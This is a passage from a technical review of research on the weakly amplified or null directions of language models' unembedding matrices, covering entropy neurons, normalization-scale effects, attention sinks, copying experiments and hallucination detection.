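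The threshold of 0.2 is low, however. A latent can count as null-aligned with as little as 4% (0.2²) of its encoder vector's squared length in the null subspace. A random direction would score about 0.07. The paper also describes the score as a fraction of the vector's norm, but the printed formula adds signed projections, which can cancel.

The result also depends on the autoencoders' training objective, squared reconstruction error, which gives an error along a bottom direction the same weight as an equally large error along any other. If the stream always has a large component along a bottom direction, the autoencoder needs latents to reconstruct it, whether or not the model uses it. The census is therefore good evidence that these directions are constantly active, but weaker evidence that they have a function.

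Sun and colleagues found no clear pattern in the texts that activate the null-aligned latents. The tokens that these latents promote are typically uninterpretable ones that the model has hardly been trained on. But removing some of these latents does affect the model's confidence.

### How much of the final state lies there

The bottom directions hold a surprisingly large part of the final state. Xu found that, in the raw basis, the bottom 5% of directions hold on average 24% of the state's squared norm in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. A random vector would have about 5% of its squared norm in those directions.

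These shares describe the state after it has been multiplied by γ. The normalization scale depends on the vector before that step, so the shares do not show how much the bottom directions contribute to the scale. The shares also include any component that is the same for every text. If a model always added the same large vector along a bottom direction, the share would be high even though the vector carried no information about the text.

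Xu avoids both problems by measuring each state's difference from the average in the folded and centred basis. In eight of the ten models, the squared length of this difference within the bottom 5% of directions was 2.8 to 5.6 times as large as in random subspaces of the same size. In the two smallest Pythia models, it was about the same as in the random subspaces. So in most of the models, the bottom directions hold a disproportionately large share of the variation between texts.

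In Qwen3, much of this variation lies in a few near-zero directions, which are the closest to being truly null but are among the most active. The two in Qwen3-8B account for 43% of the squared length of the departure within the bottom 5%, and the three in Qwen3-1.7B account for 38%.

Variation is also concentrated at the top of the spectrum. In the two layers before the final state, the bottom 5% of directions held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance, and the top 5% held 1.3 to 3.4 times theirs. Most directions in between held their share or less. An explanation of why activations vary so much along the bottom directions should also explain why they vary much less along the middle ones.

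### Why training might leave such directions

Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, may be one cause of the unembedding's small singular values. It encourages a model to encode information redundantly, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this makes the columns of the unembedding partly redundant too. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had used dropout. The singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was largest for the smallest ten or so. Because they compared only one pair of models, it is unclear how general the effect is. Dropout also does not explain Qwen3's near-zero directions, which come from γ.

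Xu discusses a possible explanation, which is that the loss treats plausible and implausible tokens differently. If "cup" follows a phrase three times as often as "glass", the best difference between their logits is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and a larger difference would raise the loss. If a token never follows the phrase, lowering its logit always reduces the loss. In simplified models, the weights that exclude implausible tokens therefore keep growing, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. The directions that set these odds could then end up at the bottom of the spectrum. They would be small only relative to the top directions, and the model would need them for its predictions. Xu's data fit this account of the bottom directions but do not establish that the top directions exclude implausible tokens.

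The unembedding also limits the training signal that reaches the rest of the model. Training computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which has one number per token. The gradient that reaches the final state is Wᵀg, where W is the unembedding. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that Wᵀ has its own null space, made up of patterns of logits rather than patterns of activity, with at least 49,489 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. This null space exists because there are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, and it would exist even if every singular value were large.

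Across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm lies in this null space. The part outside the null space is perpendicular to the part inside it, so by the Pythagorean theorem it has 14–31% of the gradient's norm. For comparison, the part of a random logit vector outside the null space in GPT-2 Small would have about √(768/50,257), or 12%, of the vector's norm.

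Godey and Artzi argue that this compression slows training. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters that had the same layers but unembeddings restricted to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster than the lowest-rank model did. They also trained models on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. The models failed to learn the language once it had 131,072 symbols, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times.

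Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that a low-rank unembedding also restricts what the model can predict. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving only the rank of the gradient sent back to the layers raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the unembedding raised it by 0.18. Murugan also notes that the 300 occurrences of each symbol came from only about five independent sequences. These objections show that Godey and Artzi's experiments do not isolate the gradient as the cause, but Murugan's models are too small to show what happens in large models.

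The gradient does shed some light on the bottom directions. Using the singular value decomposition,

Wᵀg = σ₁(u₁ᵀg)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀg)v₂ + …,

so each singular value also scales the training signal along its direction. Along a bottom direction, the layers get little direct feedback through the logits about what they write. They could leave a large component there at little cost.

The gradient for the unembedding's own weights is gxᵀ, where x is the normalized final state. Its size along a direction depends on how far x extends in that direction, not on the singular value. Murugan stresses that the part of g that doesn't reach the layers still trains these weights. When Murugan removed that part from the unembedding's updates in an even smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63. So if the state has a large component along a bottom direction, the unembedding gets a strong training signal there and could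 learn to amplify that component. If the singular value stays small anyway, that is hard to explain by a lack of training signal. Amplifying the direction may not have improved the predictions.

### What geometry leaves open

Cancedda considers the possibility that components writing to the dark subspace are useless, and that training has diverted their output to where it does little harm. Such a model could have the same singular values, write projections and norm shares as one that uses the subspace to adjust its confidence or pass signals between layers. Weight decay makes it less likely that the components are useless, since large useless weights should shrink, but it doesn't help identify what they are used for.

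Even if a later layer's input matrices can read from the bottom directions, a component in those directions may not affect the prediction. A head may read the component and then attend elsewhere, or a later layer may cancel its effect. Even in the final state, a small singular value does not show how much a direction matters for the prediction. Researchers have to test this by changing the component in a running model and measuring the predictions.

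## Interventions at the last layer of language models

After the last layer, a change to the residual stream can affect the prediction only directly through the unembedding or by changing the normalization scale. To separate the two effects, experimenters make the same change twice, once letting the scale adjust and once holding it fixed.

### Lowering confidence without changing the ranking

Suppose the final state has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to the state and exactly in the null space of the unembedding. The new length is √200 ≈ 14.1. The normalization divides the state by a number proportional to its length, so every logit becomes 10/14.1 ≈ 0.71 times its previous value. If two tokens hold nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 4, the difference shrinks to 2.83. The leading token stays the same, but its probability falls from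 0.982 to 0.944.

Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives the general form of this argument. If z is the final state and t is a null vector, then Wt = 0 and

W(z + t) / ‖z + t‖ = Wz / ‖z + t‖.

The null vector disappears from the numerator and affects only the length. This has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature, the number that divides all the logits before the softmax. In the example, the temperature rises from 1 to 1.41. In models with LayerNorm, the learned shift β also adds a fixed amount to each logit. The scale doesn't affect this amount, so the ranking can change slightly.

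A null vector perpendicular to the state has to be long to have much effect. Adding one of length 1 to a state of length 10 increases the state's length to only 10.05 and shrinks the logits by 0.5%. This would explain why neurons that work this way have large output weights. The effect is stronger if the state already extends along the null direction. If 5 of its 10 units of length lie along that direction, adding 1 more shrinks the logits by about 5%, and removing 1 enlarges them by about the same amount. Writing to a null direction can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it.

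### How entropy neurons affect predictions

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons, which write almost entirely to the bottom singular directions, work through the scale. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on each token, whether up or down. The average size of this change is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the scale held at its original value, which gave the direct effect. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is

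1 − direct effect / total effect.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. The share of the total effect that depends on the scale was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. This share is a rough measure, because the direct effect and the effect through the scale can push the loss in opposite directions and partly cancel.

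In LLaMA-2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread over tokens) but rarely changed the top token, as expected from the scale mechanism.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested when one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is useful by capping its activation at its average. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher when the model's prediction was right, but much lower when the model was confidently wrong, which they describe as hedging. In one text, for example, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss when a different token followed.

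A language model can predict repeated text confidently by copying what came next the first time. When GPT-2 Small was given the same 100 tokens twice, its loss and entropy dropped during the second occurrence, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping the neuron from the previous example at its average from the first occurrence lowered the entropy by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was at most 20%. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so not all entropy neurons reduce confidence.

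The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model copy the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first reading. They also replaced the output of the most important head with its average during repeated text, which removes information about the particular tokens but keeps any general signal of repetition. This lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to 8, compared with about 4 when they forced that head to attend to the first token. The neuron thus seems to respond mostly to whether text is repeated.

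These changes in activation are evidence against Katz and Belinkov's suggestion that such neurons add something like a constant bias. They also make it hard to judge from the weights how much a model uses its entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had received further training, such as instruction tuning. Both had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain the models' differences in confidence. But this comparison does not show whether post-training changes when the neurons are active.

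### Freezing the scale and removing it

Like entropy neurons, some sparse autoencoder latents write to the bottom directions. Sun and colleagues studied the latents that align with the last ten singular directions in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they held the residual stream's component along its decoder vector constant and measured the change in entropy. Some of these latents had a much larger effect than 50 random latents. For the pair of opposite latents with the largest effect, ablation lowered the entropy, and freezing the normalization scale made this drop much smaller.

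Other null-aligned latents had almost no effect on the entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest these might track attention sinks instead. Or they might only reconstruct activity that the model doesn't use. Measuring only the entropy can't distinguish between these explanations or detect a latent that swaps the probabilities of two tokens.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed the varying scale altogether. It replaced the scale with a constant in one LayerNorm after another, fine-tuning the model throughout so that it could adapt. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered set of texts, the resulting models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with LayerNorm.

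They then ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating each neuron raised the loss in the original model but had no measurable effect in the model without LayerNorm, although the neurons there still had large weights and wrote to nearly the same near-null directions. The 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, also reports that the neurons are inactive in the models without LayerNorm.

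Fine-tuning alone could have disabled the neurons, so Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model that kept its LayerNorms. In that copy, the neurons' effect weakened but did not disappear, so its complete loss seems to come from removing LayerNorm's varying scale. The direct effect of these neurons in GPT-2 is close to zero.

Ablating all three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only about 0.1%, which helps explain how a model can lose this mechanism and still predict text almost as well. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the first three entropy neurons made the model less confident, the opposite of the effect in the smaller models. This could happen if the neurons had been shortening the final state.

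Without LayerNorm, the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, a much larger drop than ablating the three neurons caused. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the loss of these neurons cannot be the only cause of the overconfidence. Models can also adjust confidence without using null directions. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia 410M that directly raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is.

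Potent directions also affect the scale. Baroni and colleagues calculated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, first with a fixed scale and then with the scale recomputed after removing the head's output. On average, the two results differed by about half the size of the true effect. Any component that changes the length of the final state changes the scale, but a null component affects the output only in this way.

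### Changing the bottom 5% with the scale fixed

Ablating a neuron tests only the direction in which that neuron writes. Xu tested the bottom 5% of singular directions at once in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 families, holding the normalization scale fixed so that only the direct effect remained.

Each model received 128 tokens of a web document and predicted the next one. Xu used 512 documents to calculate the average final state and another 1,024 to measure the effects. For each test document, Xu replaced the state's component within the bottom 5% of directions with its average. This removed what distinguished the document from others along those directions and left the rest of the state unchanged.

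For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, then rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-direction change. Without rescaling, the comparison would unfairly favor the bottom directions in most of the models, because final states vary more along them than along random directions.

Xu measured each change by its squared logit distance, D, and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, K. For small changes, the Fisher term F approximates K. In the example about pouring milk, "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Raising one of their logits by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. Making the same change to two tokens with almost no probability gives the same D, but F is close to zero.

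In every model, the bottom-direction changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, but they changed the prediction several times as much on average. They also raised the loss several times as much. When Xu repeated the test without centring the unembedding over the vocabulary, the bottom-direction changes gave 0.10 to 0.29 times the D of random changes and 3.9 to 11.2 times the K.

The changes also altered the top token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for random changes of the same length. Xu held the normalization scale fixed in all ten models, and with RMSNorm that scale can't reorder the logits because it multiplies them all by the same positive number. The effect on the top token must therefore have passed directly through the unembedding.

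Letting the scale adjust made little difference to this comparison. Across a wider set of tests, it multiplied the ratio of bottom-direction to random values of K by 1.00 to 1.21. Xu also removed the part of the logit change proportional to the original logits, which a uniform rescaling would produce. The remaining effect was still larger than for random changes by the Fisher measure.

Xu next divided all the singular directions into 20 equal groups and calculated F/D for each. For most groups, this ratio was within a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rose steeply only in the last few groups and was highest in the bottom 5% in every model. Singular values cancel out of F/D, so their small size alone can't explain the rise. The plausible tokens must therefore differ unusually strongly along these directions.

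The top directions still matter more overall, except in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the component in the top 5% of directions with its average raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine models, compared with 0.17 to 1.23 for the bottom 5%. (An extra loss of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.) The word "disproportionately" in the paper's title refers to the bottom directions' effect relative to how far they move the logits.

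Affecting the prediction more than random directions do is also a fairly low standard. Xu tested the directions along which final states vary most, and changes there affected the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of equal length. But in nearly every model, these changes also moved the logits about as far as random changes did, or farther. The bottom directions are unusual because they affect the prediction so much while moving the logits so little.

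### A large effect in a minority of texts

The effect varied widely between documents, which the averages don't show. The bottom-direction change affected the prediction more than random changes did in only 47–68% of documents. In the median document, the extra loss compared with random changes was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.02 nats. The 10% of documents with the greatest extra loss accounted for 63–115% of the total extra loss. This share exceeds 100% when the bottom-direction change raised the loss less than random changes did in the remaining documents combined.

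To find out what distinguishes these documents, Xu looked at the two most probable tokens in each. If their unembedding vectors are w₁ and w₂, a change δu in the normalized state changes the difference between their logits by (w₁ − w₂) · δu. Only the part of w₁ − w₂ that lies in the bottom directions can respond to a change there. Xu therefore calculated

share = ‖P(w₁ − w₂)‖² / ‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where P projects onto the bottom 5% of directions. For a random vector, the expected share is 5%.

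The share for the two leading tokens was several times higher on average. Xu sorted the documents by share into ten groups. The extra loss stayed near or below zero in groups with an average share below 5%, and rose only above that level.

Most of this difference comes from how common the tokens are. The share for two tokens drawn according to how often the model predicts them was 7 to 11 times that for two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The share for the two leading tokens was another 1.3 to 1.6 times higher. The bottom directions therefore mainly distinguish between tokens that are often plausible, with a smaller contribution specific to the text.

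The "cup" and "glass" example is somewhat oversimplified. Between 85% and 99% of the extra change in the prediction involved the two leading tokens, but the larger part of it usually moved probability between this pair and all the other tokens rather than within the pair. In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the second most probable token replaced it less often than under random changes.

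Replacing a component with its average can also create a state that never occurs naturally. Xu partly addressed this by swapping components between documents. Suppose one text's top token is "cup" and its second choice is "glass", while another text's top token is "glass". If the bottom directions contain part of the choice, giving the first text the second text's bottom component should move the first text's prediction toward "glass". In nine models, such swaps moved predictions toward the other text's top token more than random swaps of the same length did. The median shift beyond that of random swaps was 15–54% of the difference between the two texts' log-odds for the two tokens. In Qwen3-8B it was 13%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

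The swap is better evidence than the averages that the bottom component contains usable information about the next token. The combined state is still artificial, since its two parts come from different texts. The shift was also no larger than expected from the share of w₁ − w₂ that lies in the bottom directions, so the swap gives no evidence of an effect beyond that geometry.

### Temperature and truncation

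If the effect depends on a few plausible tokens, it should disappear when the probability is spread almost evenly over all tokens. Xu tested this by changing the softmax temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, which concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, changes along the bottom directions affected the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes. At a temperature of 8, they affected it only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much. This nearly matches the ratio of the squared logit distances, as expected, because K becomes proportional to D when the probabilities are nearly uniform.

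The state and the unembedding were the same at every temperature, so the weights alone can't determine how null the bottom directions are. The model's natural confidence had a similar effect. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the lowest-entropy third of documents and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the highest-entropy third.

The result also has a practical use in compression. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values makes a matrix smaller while keeping it as close as possible to the original. Xu removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions in this way and, for comparison, the same number of random directions. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones in every model and at every percentage. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats.

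This difference arises partly because final states vary so much along the bottom directions. Unlike in the main test, Xu did not adjust the random changes to the same length. The truncation result therefore shows how much deleting these directions harms a real model, but only the equal-length test shows that their effect isn't simply due to a larger change.

Ranking the same singular directions by their expected effect on the prediction worked better. At 20%, this method raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation, and at most 27% of the directions it removed were also removed when ranking by singular value. A third method minimized the error in the logits while accounting for how much final states vary in each direction. It usually did even better, although it doesn't consider which tokens are plausible. The poor results therefore came from ranking by singular values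 alone. Xu did not retrain the models after truncation, and retraining might undo some of the increase in loss.

### A conflict with earlier removal tests

*HARP* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, calls the bottom 5% of directions a "reasoning subspace" and the rest a "semantic subspace". According to Xu, *HARP* removed the bottom directions from the final state and found that the tokens the model had generated kept their top rankings. If that were true in general, these directions would have little effect on which token is chosen next.

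Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models used for HARP, with the same raw, uncentred singular directions. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The prediction changed 4.3 times as much as after the random removals.

In the two Qwen3 models, whether HARP's removal is more harmful than random removals depends on the measure. The original top token stayed first in 15–16% of documents after HARP's removal and in 5–13% after random removals, so HARP's removal looks slightly less harmful. But the token's median rank fell further after HARP's removal, to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals. Both kinds of removal are drastic in these models because the bottom directions hold about half or more of the state's squared norm, and the random removals match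 that length.

Xu's retest shows that HARP's conclusion fails on ordinary web text in a model that HARP used. HARP's measurements may still be correct, since HARP used different prompts and a different way of scoring. Xu also discusses Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), who found that removing the smallest 5–15% of singular values left task accuracy largely unchanged. Accuracy on a task can stay the same while many individual predictions change, for instance if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses.

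### How null the effective null space is

Xu's results make it hard to call the bottom 5% of directions an effective null space in the ten models. By the Fisher measure, a random step within these directions changes the prediction more, on average, than an equally long random step in the whole space. Calling the directions "weakly amplified" describes their singular values without implying that their effect on the prediction is negligible.

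The result held fairly widely across Xu's tests, which varied the amount of preceding text, used computer code as well as web text, and included two instruction-tuned models. In all 56 combinations, the bottom directions had the highest ratio of prediction change to logit distance. The equal-length comparison failed in only one, Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code. But the largest model had about 8 billion parameters, no input was longer than 128 tokens, and the instruction-tuned models read plain text without the usual chat formatting. Xu also studied only the final state, where no later layer can use or correct the change.

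The case for a null space is much stronger for smaller sets of directions, such as the dozen or so in GPT-2 Small with near-zero singular values. GPT-2's entropy neurons lose their effect when the scale is held fixed. Xu did not test GPT-2, and in the models Xu did test, no gap in the singular values separates the bottom 5% from the rest.

The Qwen3 results support the same distinction. The 5% cutoff combined a few nearly null directions with many that aren't. The nearly null ones make up much of the length of the bottom-direction change but barely affect the logits. When Xu left them out and compared changes along the remaining directions with random changes of the same length, the effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 and 4.1 to 7.7 and 8.5 times that of the random changes.

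Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 1% in most models, so the two groups of results concern different sets of directions as well as different interventions. The results overlap most in Pythia 410M and 1B, where they agree fairly well. Only 30–40% of the entropy neurons' effect in these models depended on the scale, which leaves a substantial direct effect.

The LLaMA-2 results are harder to reconcile. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in the 7B model depends on the scale, yet Cancedda found that removing the bottom 5% after LLaMA-2's final layers raises the loss more than removing a random subspace does. These findings can both be true because each neuron writes along one fixed direction. The plausible tokens may differ little along that direction but strongly along others in the bottom 5%, so the subspace can matter for the prediction even if some vectors in it have almost no direct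 effect.

One vector can also change the logits both directly and through the scale. In the example with a logit difference of 4, suppose the added vector is only approximately null and directly reduces the difference by 1, to 3. The change in scale then shrinks it to 2.12, and the leading token's probability falls to 0.893, compared with 0.944 from the change in scale alone. If the original difference were only 0.5, the direct effect would turn it into −0.5 and put the other token first. The change in scale would then bring this closer to zero, at −0.35, lowering the new leading token's probability.

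## Interventions at earlier layers of language models

Later layers and token positions can still use a component of the residual stream at a middle layer, unlike one in the final state. An intervention at a middle layer can therefore have a large effect on the output even along a direction that the unembedding barely amplifies.

Suppose that the residual stream has two coordinates, that the unembedding reads only the first, and that the next layer adds three times the second coordinate to the first. The state (1, 2) then becomes (7, 2), and the output is 7. The logit lens gives 1 for the earlier state. Setting the second coordinate of that state to zero does not change the logit lens result, but it lowers the output from 7 to 1.

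A small change δ in a middle layer changes the final vector at the same position by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to the earlier one. Ignoring the final normalization, the logits change by about WJδ, where W is the unembedding. The logit lens computes Wδ, so it leaves out what later layers add in response to δ. A change that is null under the logit lens (Wδ = 0) can therefore still affect the logits through later layers (WJδ ≠ 0).

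A component that is exactly null to the unembedding can also change the prediction at a later position through attention. An attention head scores the positions it can read from and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. If eleven tokens all have a score of 0, each gets 9% of the attention. If adding the component to one of them raises that token's score to 5, it gets 94%, and the head copies mostly from it.

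*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the logit lens assumes every layer uses the same coordinates. The paper's Jacobian lens replaces W with WJ̄, where J̄ is the average Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions. It gives meaningful readings in layers where the logit lens's readings are uninterpretable, but is noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

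Averaging over texts can also hide a direction's effects. If a direction raises the logit for "cup" in some texts and lowers it in others, its average effect can be close to zero. A direction that helps an attention head find the right word to copy might have no consistent effect on any particular token. Researchers have to change the component and run the rest of the model to find such effects.

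### The bottom band and the attention sink

Cancedda made the first systematic test of this kind. He ordered the singular directions of the LLaMA-2 unembeddings from most to least amplified and divided them into 20 equal bands. A spectral filter keeps the first k bands and deletes the rest. Cancedda applied these filters either to the output of a single MLP layer or to the whole residual stream after a layer, and measured the loss on 405 short web texts. If the bottom band contained only noise, deleting it should have changed the loss very little.

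In LLaMA-2 13B, filtering the MLP at layer 0 or layer 3 had a much larger effect than filtering any other MLP. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter kept the last band. Cancedda also tried a gentler filter that removed only what was dark for both the unembedding matrix and the embedding matrix (which supplies each token's initial vector). Before about layers 20–25 of 40, applying even this filter to the whole residual stream did more harm than deleting random directions.

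The model writes a large dark vector at the first token in layer 3. An attention head copies something from whatever it attends to, so a vector with little effect on the logits makes a good attention sink. In the last few layers, the model replaces this vector with an ordinary prediction for the first position. The 7B model writes its version at layer 1, and the 70B model builds its version in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

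Cancedda tested whether the bottom band also matters at other tokens by swapping the filtered components between texts, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting them. Every text began with the same special token, so the swap changed every position except the first. With swapping, sparing the bottom band did not produce a sharp drop in the loss. The drop reappeared when Cancedda filtered only the first position. He concluded that the bottom band's main function is to provide the attention sink.

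If so, removing other weakly amplified directions should do little harm as long as the sink survives. Cancedda tested this with filters that keep the bottom band and delete the bands just above it. Deleting 25% of all directions this way after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats, a fall of about 24% in the typical probability of the correct token. Tests on code and on the other two model sizes supported the result.

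The effect also appeared in generated text. When Cancedda applied the gentler filter after layer 3 at a 10% cutoff, the 13B model responded to a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears with a string of letters and numbers such as "the 15, the 16". With a filter that removed the same share of directions but spared the sink, it wrote a coherent paragraph about bears. Cancedda suggests that without a sink, heads copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition.

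In the 13B model, Cancedda found that about 3% of the token–layer pairs he examined, excluding the first token, received steady attention from many later tokens. From about layer 13, these tokens' states had an unusually large dark component, which pointed in a different direction from the first token's. Cancedda left open whether these tokens were additional sinks or served another purpose.

His main measure could also miss a more specialized role for the dark components. The texts averaged only about 33 tokens, and the loss was averaged over all of them. If the dark components at later tokens mainly help the model copy from much earlier in the text, short texts would contain few tokens for which that matters.

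### Copying and following a text

Alexandra Kuleshova and colleagues measured copying directly in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sequences of 64 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, so that the models could predict the second half only by copying the first.

In each test, the researchers chose four consecutive layers and swapped the components along the bottom 5% of directions between states at the same position in different sequences. They then rescaled each state to its original length. They left the first token unchanged, so its attention sink stayed intact.

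In Qwen3-8B, swaps in windows starting at layers 4 to 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero, with drops of up to 95%. Copying declined much less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Swapping only 64 or 128 directions in Qwen3-8B also made copying worse, but less so than swapping all 205.

Any sufficiently harmful intervention would stop a model from copying, so Kuleshova and colleagues compared each swap of the bottom directions with a swap of a band from the middle of the spectrum that raised the loss on Wikipedia articles by the same amount. The middle swaps left copying largely intact in Qwen3-8B. In Llama, they reduced accuracy less than the bottom swaps did, even in layers 24–27, where the middle swaps raised the loss on the repeated tokens more.

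Matching the damage often required a middle band with many more directions than the bottom 5%. For layers 16–19 of Qwen3-8B, the middle band contained 3,690 of the 4,096 directions. For layers 8–11 and 20–23, it contained only 205, the same number as the bottom 5%, so those windows provide the simplest comparison. The control matches the harm to ordinary text but not the length of the change, so the bottom-direction swap could still have been the larger disturbance.

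The next experiment tested whether the same directions help a model follow a text that contradicts what it learned in training. In one example from the NQ-Swap dataset, an altered passage names Gyanendra of Nepal, instead of Paul Hogan, as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. Kuleshova and colleagues counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the answer it gave without the passage. They also used a similar dataset, ConflictQA, and three sets of yes-or-no questions with no passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan.

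In layers 20–23, they shuffled the bottom components among the positions within each text, again leaving the first token unchanged. The table shows the share of examples in which the model preferred the target answer. The target was the passage's answer in the first two datasets and the true answer in the yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Bottom directions shuffled |
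|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual recall | 0.95–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual recall | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the bottom directions made the model much less likely to follow the passage but hardly affected factual recall. Shuffling the middle directions had the opposite pattern, with more harm to recall. General damage would not produce this difference. The effect grew with the number of bottom directions shuffled. On NQ-Swap, the share of answers that followed the passage fell to 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64 and 0.37 with 128.

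After the intervention, the model seems to have lost access to the passage's answer and relied on general plausibility. Kuleshova and colleagues scored a plausible wrong answer that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory, and its likelihood rose almost exactly as much as that of the remembered answer. The share of 0.22 therefore may not mean that the intervention made the model rely on its memory.

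The factual questions are an imperfect contrast because answering them also requires the model to use its context. To say whether Tokyo is in Japan, the model must carry information from the word "Tokyo" to the position where it answers. It may already have done so by layer 20, or a short question may be easier to process than a long passage. The results therefore show a selective loss, but they do not establish that the model needs the bottom directions whenever it uses context.

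The researchers also changed the balance between the bottom component and the rest of the state without replacing either one. They computed

(1 + α)h_dark + (1 − α)h_rest

and rescaled the result to its original length. Increasing α made both models more likely to follow the passage, though in Llama the effect peaked at about α = 0.2. Doing the reverse made them less likely to follow it. These gains are useful evidence because damaging a model would not normally make it better at following a text.

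### What remains of Cancedda's conclusion

The new experiments are consistent with Cancedda's measurements. In both studies, swapping the bottom components at later tokens raised the average loss on ordinary text only slightly in most layers. Kuleshova and colleagues found a large effect because they used tasks that depend on copying and on following a passage. Cancedda's evidence for the attention sink stands, but the bottom directions may have an important function at other tokens even if swapping them barely changes the average loss.

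Copying is also similar to the long-range memory that Cancedda originally suspected. It is unclear how general this role is, since the effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in Qwen3-8B, and Cancedda studied LLaMA-2. The swaps also don't show how the directions help with copying. The directions might contain the words to be copied or help attention heads find those words. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the directions influence attention heads but have not traced the mechanism.

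The model's errors after a swap could distinguish these possibilities. If the bottom components contain the words, a model that receives them from another sequence should tend to copy that sequence's tokens. If they only help heads find the right position, the model might attend to the wrong position and copy a wrong token from its own sequence.

The first and last layers behaved differently from the middle ones. Changes to the last four layers raised the loss substantially in both models. In the final layer, the bottom directions made up 11% of the logit vector's length in Qwen3-8B and 25% in Llama, so changing them changes the logits directly. This agrees with Xu's finding that the bottom 5% affects the final prediction.

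### Detecting hallucinations

Researchers have also used the bottom directions to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. Because a detector reads the model's state without changing it, it can show that a direction contains useful information, but not that the model uses that information.

Kuleshova and colleagues built DarkLens to detect answers that a supplied text doesn't support. It mainly uses the dark matter ratio, ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, where h is the state at a chosen layer and P projects onto the bottom directions. A low ratio suggests that the model is relying little on the text. DarkLens combines this ratio with a measure of how much the MLP layers change the logit lens's prediction, which serves as a sign that the model is using facts stored in its weights.

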